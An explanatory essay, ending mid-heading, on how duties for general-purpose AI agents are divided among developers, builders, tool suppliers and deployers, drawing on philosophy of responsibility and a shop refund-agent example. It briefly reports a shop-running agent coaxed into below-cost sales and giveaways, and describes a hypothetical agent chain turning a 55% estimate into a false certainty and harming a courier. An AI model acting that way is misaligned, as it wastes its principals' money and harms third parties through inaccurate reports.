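# How to divide the remaining human duties for general-purpose AI agents between developers and deployers

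## Who shapes an AI agent's conduct, and what do people still owe after handing it a task?

A general-purpose AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions across many kinds of task with limited human involvement. A large language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots, works out what to do next. The agent then acts through tools, mostly ordinary code, that let it search the web, query a database, send an email or make a payment. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent takes the actions itself. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), the human user sets the goal, and the agent chooses the means and changes them as new information comes in.

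An agent that chooses how to do a task can do things nobody asked for. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers for drinks that the staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version with improved oversight did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for the vending machine.

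The losses were small, but it is already hard to say who was responsible for preventing them. Anthropic had trained the model, the people in the office had coaxed it, and somebody had decided how much the agent could spend without asking.

### The chain behind one refund

From here on, the main example is an online shop that uses an agent to handle refund requests. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the United Kingdom, also includes this case. A customer writes that her kettle has stopped working and asks for a refund. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the request against the law and the shop's returns policy, and then pays or refuses. At least five parties have shaped what the agent does, and lawyers and regulators call them a value chain.

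By training the language model, the model developer shaped the agent's dispositions, such as how closely it follows instructions, how easily a pushy customer can persuade it, and whether it invents a returns policy when it cannot find one. The developer did this without knowing about the kettle or the shop, because the same model also writes software and summarises contracts for other firms.

Tool suppliers provide the services the agent calls, here a payment service and a connection to the order database. They decide what each tool does, who may use it and how often, but not when the agent calls it.

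A software firm, the system builder, connected the model to the tools. It wrote the instructions that the agent receives before every conversation (check the purchase date, never pay out more than the price) and built the screen where a human can approve or block a payment. It sells the same agent to many shops.

The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use under its own authority. It gives the agent its returns policy and sets the agent's permissions, such as whether it may pay out £50 or £500 without approval and which customer records it may read. The shop also chooses which employee, if any, checks the results.

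The customer is the end user. She supplies the task through what she types and the photographs she attaches. In an office product, the end user would more often be an employee.

An agent can also affect people outside the chain. Suppose the agent concludes that the courier broke the kettle and files a complaint, and the courier loses work as a result. He is an affected third party, and he may never learn that an agent was involved.

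Real chains are often longer. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) drew up with more than 20 members of the country's legal community, adds the platforms on which builders assemble agents. A working annex also separates the company that makes the software for coordinating an agent's steps from the company that runs that software day to day.

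Chains can be shorter too, because one firm may fill several roles. A model developer that sells a finished assistant to the public is also its system builder, and there may be no separate deployer. A shop with its own engineers can build its refund agent in-house. The line between user and deployer can also be unclear. IMDA's working group imagined a consumer who tells her personal assistant agent to check with her before buying anything. The group briefly considered calling her a deployer because she was setting goals and constraints, but decided she was still a user. It is safer to classify a party by what it did to the agent than by what it calls itself.

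The customer sees only the refusal. It may have come from the model's tendency to misread dates, a badly worded line in the builder's instructions, or a returns policy that the shop forgot to update. If all three contributed, there may be no single party to fairly blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

### The same roles under other names

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, distinguishes providers of general-purpose AI models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, as Gardhouse and colleagues set out. The Act therefore calls both the model developer and the system builder "providers", one of a model and the other of a system, and the shop is a deployer. Someone who uses an agent for personal purposes is not a deployer under the Act.

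Other writers use the same words differently. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model for a particular use, and they call the Act's deployer a "user". A reader who applied the Act's definitions to their paper would mistakenly assign the software firm's duties to the shop.

| Role | EU AI Act | IMDA | Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Model developer | Developer |
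| System builder | Provider of an AI system | System provider | Deployer |
| Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Professional user |
| End user acting privately | Outside the definition of deployer | End user | Non-professional user |
| Affected third party | Affected person | Third party | Recipient |

Some texts also say "operator" for the deployer.

### What stays with people

A residual duty is one that a person or organisation still has after someone delegates a task to an AI agent. For the refund agent, this duty has six parts.

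Somebody has to limit what the agent may do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that an agent should have only the permissions its task needs, and that irreversible actions call for tighter control. Sending an email, for example, can do harm that drafting it can't. Issuing a refund falls in between, because the shop can ask for the money back but may not get it.

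Somebody has to monitor the agent. The CMA expects a person with appropriate experience to review the agent's exchanges with customers regularly, and to check that its decisions reflect what each customer asked for and any differences in time limits or amounts. Somebody also has to be able to intervene by blocking a payment, taking over a conversation or switching the agent off. The supervisory duty consists of limiting the agent, monitoring it and intervening.

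Somebody has to correct an agent that goes wrong. If it keeps overlooking the shop's extended returns period, the CMA wants the business to refine the instructions or the workflow quickly. This does not compensate the customers the agent has already turned away, who still need their refunds.

Developers and deployers also have a duty to inform. Customers should know that they are dealing with an AI system where this might affect their decisions, and the shop can hardly supervise the agent well if the model developer doesn't disclose a known weakness. Somebody also has to compensate people who suffer losses. A business that breaks British consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate its customers.

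These duties do not all have to belong to one party. The shop can cap the size of refunds but must rely on the model's developer to retrain it, and the developer cannot see the shop's returns policy.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) suggests that starting up an AI system is less like delegation than activation, which needs no acceptance and transfers nothing. Delegation between people, as the paper describes it, transfers responsibility for carrying out a task along with the power to do so, and normally involves some acceptance by the person who receives it. A clerk who agrees to handle refunds, for example, takes on duties of her own, and her employer can dismiss and sue her if she pockets the money. The shop remains answerable to its customers for what she does, so both she and the shop owe something. On this view, if an agent replaces the clerk, only the shop still has duties, while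 customers are owed exactly what they were owed before.

Papers on AI agents define delegation differently. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it narrowly as the transfer of authority to execute a task. Tomašev and colleagues' definition includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability, and applies to both human and AI recipients. They propose that at set points in a long chain of delegation, an agent should either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority.

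An AI agent today could not literally accept that liability. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, hold that an AI system can have tasks but not duties, and that talk of transferring moral duties to it is illegitimate and lets people dodge their own. They reason that AI systems "cannot choose not to act as they do", which is debatable. The legal argument is stronger, because AI systems are not legal persons anywhere. A customer therefore cannot sue the refund agent, and if she could, it would have no money of its own to pay her. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever takes on a task, human or AI, should deposit a stake before starting. This might well get victims paid, but the money has to come from some person or company, which would bear the loss. Their proposal makes better sense as a way for the firms behind the agents to divide liability among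 themselves.

### Blame, duty and liability

If the duties stay with people, the next question is who is responsible, but "responsible" has several meanings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* distinguishes retrospective responsibility, which concerns praise and blame for what has happened, from prospective responsibility, which concerns what someone has a duty to take care of. For example, before anything has gone wrong, a doctor is already responsible for prescribing the right drug and the patient for taking it correctly. Porter and colleagues use a finer division that goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: causing something, having a role with duties attached, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. Dividing the duties around an agent requires keeping three notions separate.

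*Blame* concerns what has already happened. According to Porter and colleagues, blaming a party for a harm is fair only if that party helped to cause it, could have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a standard of care or respect it owed to others.

*Forward-looking responsibility* means having to see to it that something happens or does not happen, whether or not one is to blame for anything. The responsible person must secure the result but can choose the method. A manager who must see to it that customers get the refunds they are due can check cases by hand, hire someone to do it, or buy better software, but she cannot leave the refunds to chance.

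*Liability* is a legal obligation to pay compensation or bear another sanction. It often follows blame but does not have to. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, points out that someone can be vicariously responsible without having played any part in causing the harm. The usual case is an employer who has to pay for an employee's wrong. Porter and colleagues treat causing the harm as a necessary condition of liability, which therefore seems too strict as a general rule.

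With the refund agent, the three can fall on three different parties. Suppose the supplier of the database connection releases an update without bothering to test it, and the update makes every purchase date appear a month too early. The agent starts refusing refunds that customers are entitled to. Under its service contract, the software firm that built the agent monitors it day and night and controls the switch that takes it offline. The shop checked the agent carefully before using it, has kept reviewing its decisions, and has so far seen no sign of trouble.

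The tool supplier is to blame here because it was careless. The software firm has done nothing wrong, but the duty to stop the refusals falls on it first. The customers' claim is against the shop, which sold them the kettles. The law firm Knights' *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI* explains that an AI agent is not a party to a contract under UK law, so any claim for breach has to be against the business. The CMA likewise treats a business as responsible for its agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. Whether the shop can recover its money from the software firm or the tool supplier is a separate question.

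The division is this clear only because of the facts chosen. If the shop had received forty complaints and left them unread for a week, it would also deserve blame. So would the software firm if its staff had ignored an alarm, since neglecting a forward-looking duty is one of the most common ways to earn blame. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as quoted in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on human-AI military teams, covers both past and present duties in one question: "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?"

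Treating fault, payment and repair as a single question does practical harm. A shop may refuse to pay its customers because it blames the supplier, and a software firm may delay the repair because it expects the shop to pay.

### Who holds which duty, and who is next in line

Developers, deployers and users want different things. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a report on a discussion among industry, government and academic participants in Singapore, records that developers hope to market their models without significant liability for what deployers do with them, that deployers do not want to answer for factors beyond their control, and that users want assurance of protection. All three wishes are reasonable, but no arrangement can satisfy them all in full, because a loss that developers and deployers both avoid will stay with the customer or the courier.

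For every duty that remains after people hand over a task, they need to settle who should hold it and who must take it up if that party fails. *What's my role?* mentions three ways in which the duties attached to a role can fail: nobody assigns them, two parties hold the same one, or nobody tells the holder. One can add a fourth, in which the holder knows about the duty but does not act. For example, if the software firm's night desk is empty when the dates go wrong, the agent will keep refusing refunds until morning unless the shop has its own switch and someone who knows when to use it.

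## Why can responsibility disappear when many parties each do a part?

The problem of many hands takes its name from *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, where Thompson (1980) observed that it is difficult to hold any one official morally responsible for a modern state's decisions because many officials contribute to them in many different ways. The usual responses were to blame whoever was in charge or the institution as a whole, and Thompson thought that both distorted the idea of responsibility. A minister may have had no way of knowing what happened four levels below her, and blaming only the institution treats a clerk who falsified a file the same as one who objected.

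Thompson proposed judging each person separately. Under the criteria in his *Designing Responsibility* (2017), a person is responsible if their acts or omissions were a cause of the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Most of the argument is then about excuses. A common one is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true in a large organisation because officials are easy to replace. But if this excuses one official, it also excuses everyone who could have replaced them, and nobody is responsible.

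*Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) discusses a puzzle from earlier work that has the same structure. Three people who don't know about one another each pour some of a substance into a lake, and two portions are enough to poison it. If any one of them had not done so, the other two portions would still have poisoned the lake. The ordinary test of causation counts an act as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, so by that test none of them caused the harm. Van de Poel and Sand are inclined to hold all three responsible. They suggest a weaker test, under which a person's act only has to make the difference in some possible scenario, but they concede that it may be too weak.

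The firms behind a refund agent could offer the lake excuse too. Suppose the model tends to misread dates, the software firm's instructions are badly worded, and the shop's returns policy is out of date. Suppose also that any two of these faults would make the agent refuse a valid claim. Each firm can then truthfully say that fixing its own fault alone would not have got the customer her money. That does not clear any of them on either Thompson's view or the weaker test.

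Ignorance is often a poor excuse as well. Thompson does not require an executive to have foreseen the particular mistake a subordinate made, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. A shop that puts an agent in charge of refunds should have known that agents sometimes get dates wrong, even if it did not foresee trouble over one kettle.

Even so, Thompson (2014) accepts in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that after a large disaster, one can blame everybody who made a mistake and still find that the harm far exceeds the sum of what they did. His example is the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico.

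### Four barriers in computing

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Singhal (2026) recounts in *The Conscience Fallacy* that she listed it as the first of four barriers to accountability. Another was bugs, because people who expect all software to contain errors come to treat the resulting harm as bad luck. The other two were the habit of blaming the computer and the way firms own software without accepting liability for what it does. The four barriers reinforce one another. For example, a shop assistant who tells a customer that "the system won't allow it" is blaming the computer, but when several firms are behind the system, she may not know whom else to name.

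Singhal thinks that the habit of blaming the computer has entered AI safety policy. When people say that a model "went rogue", they leave out whoever trained it, connected it to tools and gave it a goal. He cites, for example, a Californian law on the most capable models that counts certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer as critical safety incidents. This criticism goes a little far because, as he acknowledges, such laws also place duties on developers. His criticism is stronger for accident reports, where investigators can stop at "the model went rogue" when they should also ask who gave the agent its permissions.

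### A responsible group with no responsible member

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart defined the problem more exactly in a 2015 book. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, the problem arises when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not to hold any individual in it responsible.

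This can happen because each party may fail to meet a different condition for blame. *Gone with the Wind*, a paper on contamination by genetically modified crops, adds capacity (having the means to act) to the conditions that Porter and colleagues set out. Suppose nobody had been careless in the database update that made every purchase date appear a month too early. The tool supplier announced the new date format and followed a sound procedure, so it did no wrong. The model developer had finished training long before and had never heard of the shop, so it could not foresee the clash. The software firm asked for more time to test, but the supplier withdrew the old format on a fixed day, which left the firm little freedom. The shop could see the refusals but not the dates behind them, so it lacked the capacity to find the fault.

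Together they could easily have prevented the refusals by running one real order through the whole chain, so it makes sense to hold the group responsible. Thompson would probably look harder at the individuals first, and ask why the software firm did not warn the shop that it had run out of time. Many apparent gaps in responsibility disappear when someone asks such questions.

A value chain is less obviously a group in the required sense, because its members may share no aim beyond getting paid. The 2015 book allows for this with a category of loose collections of agents who have no common aim but can reasonably be expected to organise themselves to avoid harm. That description fits firms that trade with each other every day well enough, but it is a poor fit for firms whose software interacts only once, for half a second.

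### Nobody to blame, or nobody on duty

*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* follows van de Poel and Zwart in distinguishing a backward-looking and a forward-looking form of the problem. In the backward-looking form, something has gone wrong and nobody can say who is responsible. In the forward-looking form, a group needs to achieve something together. For an AI agent, the forward-looking failure is that nobody had the job of preventing the harm.

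Blame depends on facts that no later decision can change. If none of the firms could have known about the wrong dates, blaming one anyway would be scapegoating. A duty about the future requires much less. Van de Poel and his co-author quote Robert Goodin's account, in which seeing to something means making sure that some process will bring it about, checking from time to time that the process still works, and changing it if it doesn't. The parties or a legislature can therefore create the duty by giving it to someone who can check and intervene.

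In the example, they could make the software firm responsible for running a real order through the chain after every supplier's update. This would not make anyone blameworthy for the refusals that have already happened, but if the dates go wrong again, people can check whether the firm ran the test. Assigning duties now makes it easier to assign blame later, because neglecting such a duty can itself be grounds for blame, as *The Food Warden*, a paper on synthetic biology, also explains.

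Thompson proposes a similar remedy, in which organisations appoint named overseers to monitor how the organisation works and change it, or recommend changes, where necessary. He admits that this involves more people, though their responsibilities are more precisely defined. It is also hard to find an overseer who is both independent and well informed, because people usually learn how an organisation works by being close to those who run it. The software firm, for example, knows the refund agent best but also has the most to lose from reporting its faults.

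Assigning duties well still requires studying past failures. The commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Thompson complains that the commission therefore reported that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which office to redesign. He wanted the names more to guide that redesign than to punish anyone.

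### Three checks that are worse than one

Spreading a duty over several parties can make each of them less careful, and an example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose the refund agent makes 10,000 wrong decisions in a year, and the software firm, the payment service and the shop each check its decisions. If each check catches 90% of errors and the checks are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, so ten wrong decisions reach customers.

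Now suppose each party knows about the other two and relaxes until it catches only half of the errors. The share that gets through is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. That is 1,250 wrong decisions, more than the 1,000 that one careful party would have let through alone.

This can happen even when every party is sensible. If the shop were the only checker, relaxing from 90% to 50% would let through another 4,000 of the 10,000 errors. If it believes the other two still catch 90% each, it expects only 100 errors to get past them, so relaxing would let through just 40 more. Careful checking takes the shop as much effort as before but seems to prevent only a hundredth as many errors. The other two can reason the same way.

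| Arrangement (invented figures) | Share of errors that gets through | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One careful party (catches 90%) | 10% | 1,000 |
| Three careful parties, independent | 0.1% | 10 |
| Three relaxed parties (each catches 50%), independent | 12.5% | 1,250 |
| One careful party and two relaxed ones, independent | 2.5% | 250 |
| Three careful parties with a shared blind spot | about 5% | about 501 |

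The 50% is only an assumption, and three equally lax checks do worse than one careful party only if each catches less than about 54% of problems. The fourth row matters more in practice. If one party has a firm duty to check and fulfils it, a quarter as many problems get through as when that party checks alone, even though the other two are lax.

All these figures except the first and the last assume independence, meaning that an error that slips past one check is no more likely than any other to slip past the next. That is often false. In the last row, 5% of all errors are of a kind that none of the three checks can detect, perhaps because all three rely on the same wrong date from the same database. Each check still catches 90% of errors overall, yet about fifty times as many get through as under independence. If all three missed exactly the same errors, the second and third checks would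 be useless, and 10% of errors would get through, or 50% of errors if the checks were relaxed.

AI makes shared blind spots more likely. Singhal points out that copies of a model share its defects, a problem reliability engineers call common-mode failure. If the software firm and the shop both use the refund agent's own model to check its work, the second check may only repeat the first. Dependence between checks can also help. If the firms agree that one will concentrate on dates and the other on amounts, they can do better than three independent checks, but somebody has to arrange that split.

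### What agents add

Long supply chains weakened accountability before AI agents existed. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software providers in the United States have in some settings shifted the management of risk onto end users, who had little practical control over it. General-purpose models divide knowledge even further. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that a firm can adapt such a model without knowing how it was built, and the original developer may not know that the adaptation exists or what it is for. Such ignorance is normal in these supply chains and does not show that anyone was careless.

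Many parties and systems shape even a single action by an AI agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) lists the standing instructions, the user's request, the text the model itself generates, and whatever comes back from tools, other agents and the surroundings. The customer's message about her kettle is only one input to the refusal.

Gardhouse and colleagues think tool suppliers may be the hardest case. A browser or payment connection may determine much of what an agent can do, but its supplier is neither a model provider nor a system provider under the EU's AI Act, which mostly leaves such suppliers' obligations to contracts. The researchers also question whether firms further down the chain can manage risks based on what the firms above them disclose. Without timely information and the technical means to monitor or override the agent, these firms cannot carry out their duties.

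When agents call other agents, there may be no human who chose the parties. Srinivasan, in a 2026 blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a coordinating agent that splits up a task and picks specialist agents from other companies while it is running. For example, the shop's refund agent might send the photograph of the kettle to another firm's claims agent, which consults a third firm's image agent. The image agent reports a 55% chance that somebody dropped the parcel. The claims agent shortens this to "dropped in transit". The refund agent then files a complaint against the courier, who loses work. The shop may not know that the other two agents exist.

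### Has the law already solved this?

Some philosophers think the problem is overstated. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call it "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility disappears when several people act together, and attribute the mistake mainly to method. Lawyers make a similar objection from practice. After a three-car crash, a court can find one driver 60% at fault and the other two 20% each, so responsibility is divided among the drivers rather than lost.

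This is a good answer to the claim that shared fault is no fault. It works less well where nobody fell short of any standard, as with the carefully announced date format, because a court then has no fault to divide. It also assumes that the court can find out what happened. Van Hees's *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design* treats many hands as a problem in which particular people are responsible but the evidence that would identify them is impractical to gather.

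The customer has little difficulty with proof, because she can claim against the shop without knowing which firm's software failed. The courier has no contract with the firms behind the other agents. To recover from them, he would have to show whose agent went wrong, which Srinivasan considers nearly impossible without a record of what passed between the agents at each handoff. She writes that most systems with several agents don't keep such a record, though she gives no figures. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars those who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. That removes one of Nissenbaum's barriers in court, but the courier still has to work out which of three companies to pursue.

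Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every handoff, a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer, and rules for dividing liability between developers whose agents combined without human approval. Technical standards for logging are already in development. With a log, the courier could see that the claims agent dropped the 55%. But to establish fault, he would still need to show that somebody had a duty to make sure the figure was passed on.

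## What makes a duty fall on one party rather than another?

People need a reason why, for example, the claims agent's owner rather than the shop or the software firm should have the duty to pass on the 55%.

Without a reason for a duty to fall on one party in particular, everyone tends to wait for someone else. *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights* (Miller, 2007) draws on studies of bystanders, which found that the more people see someone collapse in the street, the less likely anybody is to help. Miller sees two solutions. Somebody with authority, such as a police officer, can assign tasks, or a shared norm can single out one of the bystanders. The norm only has to settle who should help, because everybody already agrees that somebody should.

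Proposed norms for assigning a duty to one party rather than another come mostly from debates about poverty, pollution and war, where many states could act and each would rather another did. The usual starting point is Miller's *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), which is about remedial responsibility, a special obligation to put a bad situation right that the holder does not share equally with everyone else. Miller considers four grounds for this obligation: having caused the situation, being morally at fault for it, being able to put it right, and belonging to the same community as the people who suffer. He finds that none of them works alone.

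The tool supplier's careless database update, which made every purchase date appear a month too early, is a good case to try them on.

### Causing the harm and being at fault for it

The best-known version of the causal ground is the principle that the polluter pays. Miller (2008) argues in *Global Justice and Climate Change* that this principle discourages pollution and treats people as agents responsible for their effects on the world, good and bad. On this ground, the duty to put the refusals right falls on the tool supplier.

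But a harm usually has many causes. The software firm connected the agent to that database, the shop chose the agent, and the customer asked for a refund. The wrongful refusal would not have happened if any one of these had been missing. The people who caused a harm may also be gone. Miller makes this point about greenhouse gases, since many of those who emitted them are dead and their descendants would have to pay. The same problem can arise much sooner when a software firm disappears.

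Often nobody knows who contributed to a harm. Barry (2005) asks what people should do if they accept that contributors must put a harm right but are unsure whether they contributed. He argues that the standards of proof should differ greatly from those of courts, where wrongly holding somebody liable is a more serious concern. This seems right for a duty to investigate. If there is a one-in-three chance that the software firm's instructions caused the refusals, the firm should investigate, even though that chance would be a poor reason to make it pay.

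Moral fault rules out the customer and the shop and leaves the careless supplier. According to Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, it is widely held that the fairness of making someone pay compensation depends on how responsible they are for the harm.

But the party at fault may be the one least able to fix the problem. If a man who can't swim pushes someone into a lake, the onlookers would want the best swimmer among them to go in, and would deal with the culprit afterwards. Similarly, the tool supplier might need a week to find its own mistake, while the software firm could stop the refusals in a minute. And if duty followed fault, no one would have to act when nobody was careless, as when the supplier properly announced a new date format.

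### Being able to help and being relied on

Capacity is the ground for sending the best swimmer into the lake. If the aim is to put a bad situation right, the job should go to whoever can do it well without great burden or danger to themselves. For the wrong dates, that is the software firm. But the party that can do the job most effectively may not be the one that can do it most easily. The model developer might be able to train the next model to detect implausible dates, but only after months of expensive work, while a shop employee could easily reread a few refusals and might still miss the pattern.

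The main objection to assigning duties by capacity is that people partly choose how much capacity to have. Suppose one software firm hires a skilled monitoring team and its rival hires nobody. If duties follow capacity, every incident adds to the first firm's duties, while its rival can say it lacked the capacity to act. Capacity is a much better basis for duties if it means what a firm could have equipped itself to do at reasonable cost, rather than what it can do today.

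Robert Goodin, another political philosopher, argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that if one person's interests are vulnerable to another's actions and choices, the second person has a special responsibility to protect those interests. The more the second person can affect them, the stronger the responsibility. Goodin thought this explained the duties of parents, doctors and friends better than the usual account, which holds that people take on special duties by agreeing to them.

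The customer is vulnerable mainly to the shop, which has her money and decides whether she gets it back. The courier is vulnerable to the shop too, because he can lose his work if its agent complains about him. On Goodin's view, that vulnerability alone means the shop owes him care, even though he made no agreement with it about the agent.

Vulnerability has to be judged from the time when a party had a choice. Otherwise, a developer might escape this duty by giving up its influence, for example by publishing its model for anyone to download. It could no longer correct or withdraw the copies, so the principle, read literally, would seem to excuse it. Goodin has a good reply, which is that other people were vulnerable to the decision to publish. The developer's duty was heaviest just before release, when it could still test the model or hold it back.

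### Belonging together and gaining from the agent

Families, friends and fellow citizens commonly think they owe one another help that they do not owe to strangers. Miller counts such ties as a ground for duties too. They are less useful in a value chain, whose members may be linked only by business. They could strengthen a shop's duties towards its own staff, or a village shop's towards regular customers. But this ground leaves out strangers. A software firm on another continent shares no community with the courier, and it would be odd if that weakened his claim to an accurate complaint.

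Miller added benefit to his list in a later book, *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), on the idea that whoever gains from an activity should also bear its burdens. The shop saves wages by using the agent, and the software firm and the model developer collect fees. IMDA's working group similarly mentions that when harm occurs even though everyone took the proper safeguards, how far each party's risks match its share of the benefits may matter in deciding who bears the loss.

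Benefit cannot be the only ground, however, because a deployer would then be excused if it used its agent so badly that it gained nothing. Suppose the refund agent hands out so many goodwill vouchers that the shop would have done better without it. A customer whom the agent wrongly turned away still has as strong a claim as if the shop had profited. Benefit is also a poor guide to who should act, because earning money from an agent does not give anyone the means to stop it. Benefit is more useful for deciding who should pay for the precautions.

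### Weighing the grounds

Miller does not rank these links. In what he calls a connection theory, any of them can be enough to give a party the duty when no other party has a link. When several parties have links, Miller compares the strength of the links case by case and may divide the duty among the parties. He accepts this looseness because his first concern is that somebody helps. *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities* (Brooks, 2011) quotes him as saying that it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when somebody could relieve it.

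Brooks argues in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that the theory allows a state to escape the duty to remedy another state's suffering even when it caused that suffering and is to blame for it. The careless tool supplier could escape its duty in the same way if the software firm's greater capacity outweighed the supplier's fault.

Firms would also exploit the looseness. Miller remarks that states negotiating over climate change tend to pick whichever principle of justice suits them best. He doesn't dismiss this as hypocrisy, because having to state a principle rules out the most selfish proposals. A country that proposes "We do nothing, but everybody else does something" can't expect others to find that fair. In the refund case, though, each firm can appeal to a respectable principle. The supplier can cite the software firm's capacity, the software firm can cite the supplier's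 fault, and both can cite the wages the shop is saving.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating several duties as one. Capacity should decide who must stop the refusals tonight, because nothing else will help the customers who write in before morning. The supplier's having caused the problem is a good reason for it to correct its date format, and its being to blame is a good reason for it to bear the cost. The shop should tell customers what happened because they rely on it and know nobody else in the chain. Brooks's complaint then loses most of its force, because the software firm can have the duty to act while the supplier still pays.

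### Jobs and backups

Many duties exist because somebody has been given a job. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, bases his account of responsibility on this and gives the example of a neglected child who dies. The neighbours could watch the neglect for months, while the health visitor, an official who checks on infants, would have made only a brief inspection. People still hold the health visitor more responsible, because finding neglect was her job. The payment service in the refund chain may be like the neighbours. It might be the first to notice that refunds have dropped by half, but only the software firm has a contract to watch the agent.

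Goodin calls a person irresponsible if they never check on what they are responsible for, even if everything turns out well. A shop manager who has never looked at the agent's decisions has already failed in her job, even if the agent has made no mistakes.

This explains why a duty binds someone who already has it, but not who should have been given it. Goodin says little about that in the book, except to point to people's position, knowledge and resources, which are mostly matters of capacity. A job given to the wrong person is a counterexample. If the shop tells a temporary worker to prevent wrongful refusals but gives her no access to the order database, she has the job in name, but most of the duty stays with whoever gave it to her.

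Goodin also holds that people deserve less blame the less clear their task was. A security guard who misses a bomb has a fair excuse if he had good reason to think that a colleague was searching that corridor. But allowing firms the same excuse is dangerous, because they could profit from keeping their duties vague. A firm that could have settled who would watch the agent, but chose not to, should not be allowed to use this excuse.

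The philosopher Henry Shue gives the clearest account of what happens when the party who holds a duty fails to perform it. In *Basic Rights* (1980), he argued that every basic right gives rise to three kinds of duty: to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from others who would deprive them, and to aid those who have been deprived. Part of the duty to aid exists because people neglect the first two. In later work, Shue uses the term "default duty" for a duty that passes to a second party when the first one fails. He reasons that the victim still has the right after the first party fails to respect it, so someone else must take on the duty.

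In the refund chain, the shop is the natural party to act if the software firm does not. A default duty needs a trigger so that the second party knows when to act. For example, the two firms could agree that the shop will switch the agent off if refusals reach twice their usual rate and the software firm has not answered within thirty minutes.

The first of two serious objections is that a backup duty may be unfair to those who have already done their share. Miller raises it about climate agreements, where some countries may fail to do what they promised, and he has argued elsewhere that justice does not require the others to make up the shortfall, though humanitarian concern may. The objection matters less between firms that trade with each other, because they can agree on the backup and its price in advance, so that being on standby becomes part of the shop's fair share.

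The other objection is that the first party has less reason to do its duty if it has a reliable backup. Goodin describes a company that makes quick profits from a process it knows is harmful, then declares bankruptcy, confident that the government will clean up. He insists that the company's responsibility is not reduced, even if the government fails to act and becomes partly responsible too. He doesn't think responsibility is a fixed quantity that people divide. If two lifeguards are equally close to a drowning swimmer and neither moves, each is fully to blame. A shop that steps in for the software firm should therefore be able to charge the firm for doing so, or the firm will soon stop staffing its night desk.

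### When ordinary practice is the problem

Sometimes harm results from every firm doing what is normal in its trade. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) develops a "social connection model" for such cases, using sweatshop clothing as its example. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, who dealt with an exporter in the Philippines, who hired a contractor, who organised small factories and people sewing at home. The retailer had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner who pays too little can say, often truthfully, that he is close to insolvency and that a cheaper competitor would take his orders if he paid more.

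Young wanted to keep ordinary liability for managers who break the law and thugs who beat workers. But she thought it insufficient because it treats a wrong as a departure from an acceptable normal state, and here the normal state is itself unjust. On her model, everyone whose actions contribute to the system shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are to blame, and they can fulfil it only by acting together. *Young’s Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* finds this approach better suited to subcontracting and app-based platforms than looking to the past for a firm to blame.

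Something similar could easily happen with agents. Suppose software firms don't record what their agents pass to other agents, because storage costs money and shops buy the cheapest product. A firm that keeps no record is no more careless than its competitors, but the courier still can't find out who reported him. On Young's model, the whole trade has to change the practice. She gives more responsibility to those with more power to influence the outcome, which here would mean large model developers and the platforms on which builders assemble agents. A platform could turn on recording by default for thousands of builders. The journal version, Young (2006), adds three other ways to judge how much each party should do: privilege, an interest in change and the ability to act collectively.

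Young's model is little help in deciding who must step in when an agent is refusing refunds at two in the morning. It gives a duty to join with others, and since nobody can fulfil such a duty alone, it is hard to show that any one firm has neglected it. Young also held that victims share the responsibility, because sweatshop workers know the conditions and have the strongest interest in ending them. That reasoning is hard to apply to a courier who has never heard of the claims agent and so can hardly be expected to help reform it.

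### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

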